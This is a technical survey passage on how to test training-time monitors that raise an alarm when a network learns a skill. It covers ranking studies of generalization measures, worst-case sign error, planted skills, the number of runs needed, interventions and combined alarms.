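Few researchers have tested a training monitor on recipes that played no part in its design. Researchers have run much larger tests of generalization measures. These are numbers computed from a finished network, such as its weight norm or sharpness, that should be lower when the generalization gap is smaller. Unlike monitors, they raise no alarm and have no lead time. But they can also depend on the recipe, and the methods for detecting this can be used on monitors too.

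### Scoring measures on thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures on image classifiers. They varied seven hyperparameters, with three choices for each, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000. They stopped training each network at about the same training loss, because otherwise the loss alone could have predicted the generalization gap.

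They scored each measure by comparing its ranking of the networks with the ranking by generalization gap. The score, Kendall's τ, is the share of network pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Four networks form six pairs, so if the rankings agree on five and disagree on the sixth, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

A measure can get a high τ for a trivial reason. Jiang and colleagues describe a hypothetical measure that ranks networks by depth alone and orders networks of equal depth at random. It would get a τ of 0.362 on their networks. They therefore also calculated τ within groups of three networks that differed in only one hyperparameter, then averaged over the groups and over the seven hyperparameters. The depth measure gets only 0.11 on this score, called Ψ.

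The table shows results for three real measures. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from input to output and adds up the products. The sharpness measure is based on how far the weights can move, relative to their size, before training error exceeds 10%.

| Hyperparameter changed | Weight norm | Path norm | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
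| Dropout | −0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Learning rate | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Depth | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Optimizer | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Weight decay | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Width | −0.17 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Average (Ψ) | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.52 |

More dropout usually narrowed the gap but increased the weight norm, so the norm ranked those networks backward. All three measures did poorly when the optimizer changed, partly because the optimizers produced similar gaps. Even a ranking by the true gap, with random noise of 2 percentage points added, scored only 0.37 in that row.

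### Scoring by the worst case

An average over many settings can hide a complete failure in one of them. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, therefore scored each measure by its worst result. They compared pairs of settings that differed in one hyperparameter, such as a depth of 2 and a depth of 3, and called each pair an environment. With ten random seeds per setting, an environment contains 100 pairs of networks. If G and G′ are the generalization gaps of two networks and C and C′ are their values on the measure, the score is

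sign error = ½ × average of [1 − sgn(G′ − G) · sgn(C′ − C)],

where sgn is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. A pair adds 0 if the gap and the measure change in the same direction and 1 if they change in opposite directions, so the sign error is the share of pairs that the measure gets wrong.

A measure's robust sign error is its highest sign error in any environment. Suppose a measure is right about every pair in 19 environments and wrong about every pair in the twentieth. Its average sign error is 5%, but its robust sign error is 100%. Dziugaite and colleagues made 1.6 million comparisons with 24 measures, and every measure had a robust sign error of 100%.

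This standard is harsh because one bad environment among thousands decides the score. Random variation between seeds can also create an apparent failure when the two settings generalize about equally well. Dziugaite and colleagues discarded environments where they could not distinguish the gaps from noise, which left only 328 of the 4,000 that varied width.

Dziugaite and colleagues also reported the results separately for each kind of change, which is more useful to a team choosing a monitor. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of adding training data, with exceptions mostly in small, shallow networks. No measure was reliable when depth or width changed. The study did not vary the optimizer, so even its worst case does not cover a change from AdamW to Muon.

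### Testing for fragility

In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) call a measure fragile if a small change to training greatly changes its value but barely changes test error. They trained the same image classifier on training sets of different sizes. With SGD with momentum, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. Cutting Adam's learning rate tenfold raised it above 100,000.

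After the networks had fitted their training data, the path norm slowly declined under SGD but kept rising under Adam. At that stage, an alarm for a rising path norm would have gone off under Adam but not SGD, even though the networks generalized about equally well.

Zhang and Louis measure a quantity's fragility by how much it varies among networks with nearly identical test error, after subtracting the variation due to random seeds. The number of weights in a network gets a nearly perfect score, but it would be useless as a monitor because it never changes during training. A fragility test therefore needs to be paired with a test of whether the quantity detects anything.

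*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) comes closer to testing a monitor on new recipes. Verma trained classifiers on 998 runs to predict whether a network would generalize and continue to do so, using measurements at epoch 1,000, including the weight norm and the similarity of the attention heads. Verma then tested the classifiers on 50 runs with new seeds and two weight-decay coefficients, 0.025 and 0.04, that were absent from the training runs.

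The better classifier had an AUROC of 0.80, below the 0.85 that Verma had set in advance as the standard for calling it a predictor. The test was also fairly easy, because the training runs included decay coefficients on both sides of the new ones, such as 0.01 and 0.1, and every run used AdamW. The classifier also received the decay coefficient as an input, and it was the most important one.

### A test protocol for alarms

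No published study combines all the steps below. Several have precedents, and the others are proposals.

A team first defines the event, as Wang and colleagues did with reaching 99% test accuracy. For each recipe, it should record both the first and the sustained crossing of the threshold, as Hampton and colleagues recommend.

The team then chooses the threshold, the baseline and the measurement interval on a few calibration recipes and freezes all three. Calibrating on several recipes is a proposal; Golwala froze the thresholds after a sweep on one seed. If no single threshold works for all the calibration recipes, the team already knows it cannot use a fixed one across them.

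The test uses recipes that the team left out of calibration entirely, so no run from them can influence the threshold. Verma did this for weight decay, and extending it to optimizers, losses and architectures is a proposal. Suppose a team has 12 recipes, which combine three optimizers (including Muon) and two losses, with and without normalization layers. If it leaves out only Muon with mean-squared error and normalization, it still calibrates on three other Muon recipes. Leaving out all four is a better test of how the monitor would work for a team that had never used Muon.

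As in the studies of generalization measures, the team should start by changing one factor at a time, so that a failure has a clear cause. It should then change several together, because their effects can interact. In the collapse experiments by Janati and colleagues, for example, an accurate loss calculation protected transformers without normalization but not those with RMSNorm. Some factors cannot be changed alone. A new optimizer needs its own learning rate and weight decay, since plain SGD learned nothing at the values that worked for AdamW.

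Each recipe also needs runs in which the event cannot happen. To create such runs, Howe trained on text without repetition and Verma used random labels. Turning off weight decay is a poor substitute because it changes the recipe. Jiang and colleagues warn that conclusions from artificial data such as random labels may not apply to ordinary training, so it is safer to use more than one kind of control.

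Finally, the team reports misses, false alarms and lead time separately for each left-out recipe, and counts a late alarm as a miss. Wang and colleagues reported all three measures, but not for different optimizers. The invented results below show why it matters to report each recipe separately.

| Left-out recipe | Missed events | False alarms | Median lead in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 1,500 |
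| AdamW with mean-squared error | 0 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 900 |
| AdamW with LayerNorm | 2 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 1,200 |
| Muon | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | None |

The alarm never fires under Muon, which is also why Muon has the fewest false alarms. Over all four recipes, it still catches 72.5% of events with a false-alarm rate of 5%, so the combined results alone might make it seem good enough to use.

### Planting a skill

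A team can check a monitor for silent failures during a real training run by adding training data for a skill that the team can test directly. If the network learns the skill and the monitor raises no alarm, the monitor has missed a known event. No published work appears to have checked a training monitor this way, but two lines of research suggest how to do it.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) uses many small parity tasks, each of which is to determine whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, and it dropped sooner for tasks that appeared more often. The learning time was proportional to p^−0.81, where p is the task's share of the training data, so a task that is ten times rarer takes about 6.5 times as long to learn. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) uses the timing of the first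 skill to predict when later ones appear, in a small MLP and in a transformer.

A team could plant several such tasks at different frequencies to produce a series of events at predictable times. The exponent may change with the recipe, so the team should still measure when the network learns each task.

In the other line of research, researchers plant knowledge in language models. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments at once while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. In one, they added texts about fictional entities. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured how well the model knew the facts and adjusted how often the texts appeared, to keep the model's knowledge close to a learning curve chosen in advance. By the end, the model answered 25% of questions about the entities correctly.

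The ten experiments together changed 1.8% of the training data and had little effect on overall performance. Bordt and Pawelczyk also developed a test for whether planted items interfere with each other and found negligible interference. Their method could make it practical to plant a skill even in a large run. However, an alarm that detects a sudden drop in loss might miss gradual learning of facts, and vice versa.

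A planted skill can also be too easy or too hard to detect. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and colleagues, 2026) studied models deliberately trained to show behaviors such as sycophancy. The training method affected how well interpretability tools could recover the behavior, and some methods also damaged the model's general abilities. An alarm that fires for a damaged model may be detecting the damage. *AllotNet* (2026), a study of choices about humanitarian aid, points out that planted structure can also be too weak for any method to recover. Planting the skill at several strengths would show how weak it can be before the monitor misses it.

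The team also needs a comparison run without the skill. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) describes an established design in which researchers change one thing during pretraining and compare the model with a twin trained from the same seed. If the alarm also fires in the twin at the same step, the planted skill probably did not cause it.

### How many runs are enough

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* counts its alarm on SCAN as early in 11 of 11 runs, which leaves out the run that grokked with no detected onset. Even a true record of 11 out of 11 would be weaker than it looks. If an alarm misses a share m of events, the chance of no misses in n independent runs is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so

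m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 11, this gives a one-sided limit of 24%. A two-sided 95% interval would reach 28%. Counting the missing run as a miss (11 detections in 12) raises the one-sided limit to 34%.

| Highest miss rate to allow | Runs needed with no misses |
|---|---|
| 24% | 11 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The same calculation applies to false alarms in runs without the event. Keeping both limits at 10% takes 58 runs per recipe, or 696 for the 12 recipes above. This is feasible for small networks but not for large language models. Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 small networks.

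More seeds improve the estimate only for the recipe that produced them. With 22 perfect AdamW runs instead of 11, the limit under AdamW falls to 13%, but the extra runs tell the team nothing about Muon. To make a claim about recipes in general, the team has to count recipes instead of runs. If an alarm works on five out of five left-out recipes, it could still fail on up to 45% of all recipes, even if the five were a random sample. Teams usually choose recipes that are common or convenient, so even that limit may not hold.

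### What interventions add

A monitor's signal can correlate with generalization because the recipe affects both. To test for a direct link, Jiang and colleagues calculated how much a measure still indicates about generalization once up to two hyperparameters are known. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sharpness measure in the earlier table scored 0.054. A ranking by the true generalization gap with noise of 5 percentage points scored 0.050, so a low score can partly reflect how hard the test is.

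An intervention is more direct because it changes the signal while the recipe stays the same, as the norm-clamp experiments did. Verma reset two of a transformer's eight attention heads when the heads differed most in how widely they spread their attention. At a decay coefficient of 0.05, this reduced the peak difference, while limiting the weight norm had no significant effect. The structure of the heads therefore affects this signal, but reducing the signal did not prevent generalization in any network that completed training.

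Interventions can have side effects. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* describes mixing the activations of different training examples to manipulate their entropy, which delayed generalization. A control with the same weight norm made the norm an unlikely cause of the delay. But the mixing could have changed the gradients, the running estimates that AdamW uses to scale its steps, or the attention calculation. If it changed AdamW's estimates, the same intervention might have a different effect under SGD.

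An alarm can also be useful without tracking a cause. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. Training finds the shortest weight vector that keeps every example far enough from the boundary, so a short vector indicates a wide gap between the classes, and the model is likely to generalize. But doubling the vector's length after training changes none of the model's answers, so length predicts generalization only as long as nothing else changes it. An alarm that doesn't track a cause therefore needs especially careful testing after a recipe change.

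### Recalibrating after each change

The most direct remedy is to train some runs with known outcomes under the new recipe and set a new threshold. In Verma's results, the decay coefficient at which networks began to grok was about 0.016 for a transformer, 0.014 for Mamba, and 0.051 for an MLP. A threshold taken from the transformer would have been nearly right for Mamba but too low by a factor of three for the MLP.

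Recalibration takes dozens of training runs per recipe if the team wants tight limits on misses and false alarms. For a large model, the team would have to calibrate on smaller ones instead. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, point out that small models alone can't establish whether a result holds at a larger scale or under another recipe. A small model may also never acquire the skill being monitored, so there would be no event to calibrate on.

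The main objection to calibration is that it requires an event the team can already test for, while the monitor is most needed for traits nobody has thought of. Planted skills help only if the unknown trait affects the signal in a similar way. If the signal no longer tracks learning under the new recipe, changing the threshold will not fix the monitor.

### Choosing quantities that ignore rescaling

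A team can instead choose a quantity that stays the same when the weights are rescaled in a way that preserves the network's outputs. This is easy to check by rescaling a checkpoint and measuring the quantity again. Zhang and Louis also describe a test that covers a whole run. In a network whose normalization layers cancel the scale of its weights, training with a growing learning rate and an adjusted weight decay can produce exactly the same predictions at every step as training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay, while the weight norms become very different. Any difference between a monitor's readings on the two runs comes from scale alone.

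A quantity can be unaffected by rescaling and still depend on the training recipe. The path norm doesn't change when weights are rescaled between layers, yet its value changed about a millionfold between SGD and Adam. Other quantities are stable because they leave out information a monitor needs. Zhang and Louis favor a measure based on how likely randomly chosen weights are to fit the training data. It depends on the architecture and the data but not on the optimizer or the trained weights, so it cannot show when a particular network learns something.

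Some researchers think a measure's sensitivity to the optimizer is useful, because different optimizers can lead to different solutions. Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should change when the network's predictions do. They recommend comparing optimizers at matched points, such as when each network first fits its training data. This only partly solves the problem for a monitor of hidden learning, because two networks can agree on every training example and still differ on other inputs.

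### Combining monitors

Suppose two alarms each miss 20% of events and have a 10% false-alarm rate. If their errors are independent, responding when either one fires reduces the miss rate to 4% but raises the false-alarm rate to 19%. Responding only when both fire reduces the false-alarm rate to 1% but raises the miss rate to 36%. Measuring two quantities usually takes little compute compared with training, so the main drawback of combining alarms is the extra investigations or extra misses.

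The main objection to combining two alarms is that a recipe change can make both fail together. If both depend on weight decay shrinking the weights, removing weight decay disables both, and the combined alarm misses every event. A better pair would combine a signal from the weights with one from the outputs. In the runs by Wang and colleagues with a decay coefficient of 1, the weight norm and the residual tended to move in opposite directions over time, but they did not test the pair as a combined alarm under another optimizer.

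A combination of signals can also fit the old recipes too closely. Verma's best classifier used several and still fell short of its target at two new weight-decay settings. The choice of signals and the rule for combining them should therefore get the same test on left-out recipes as a single threshold.
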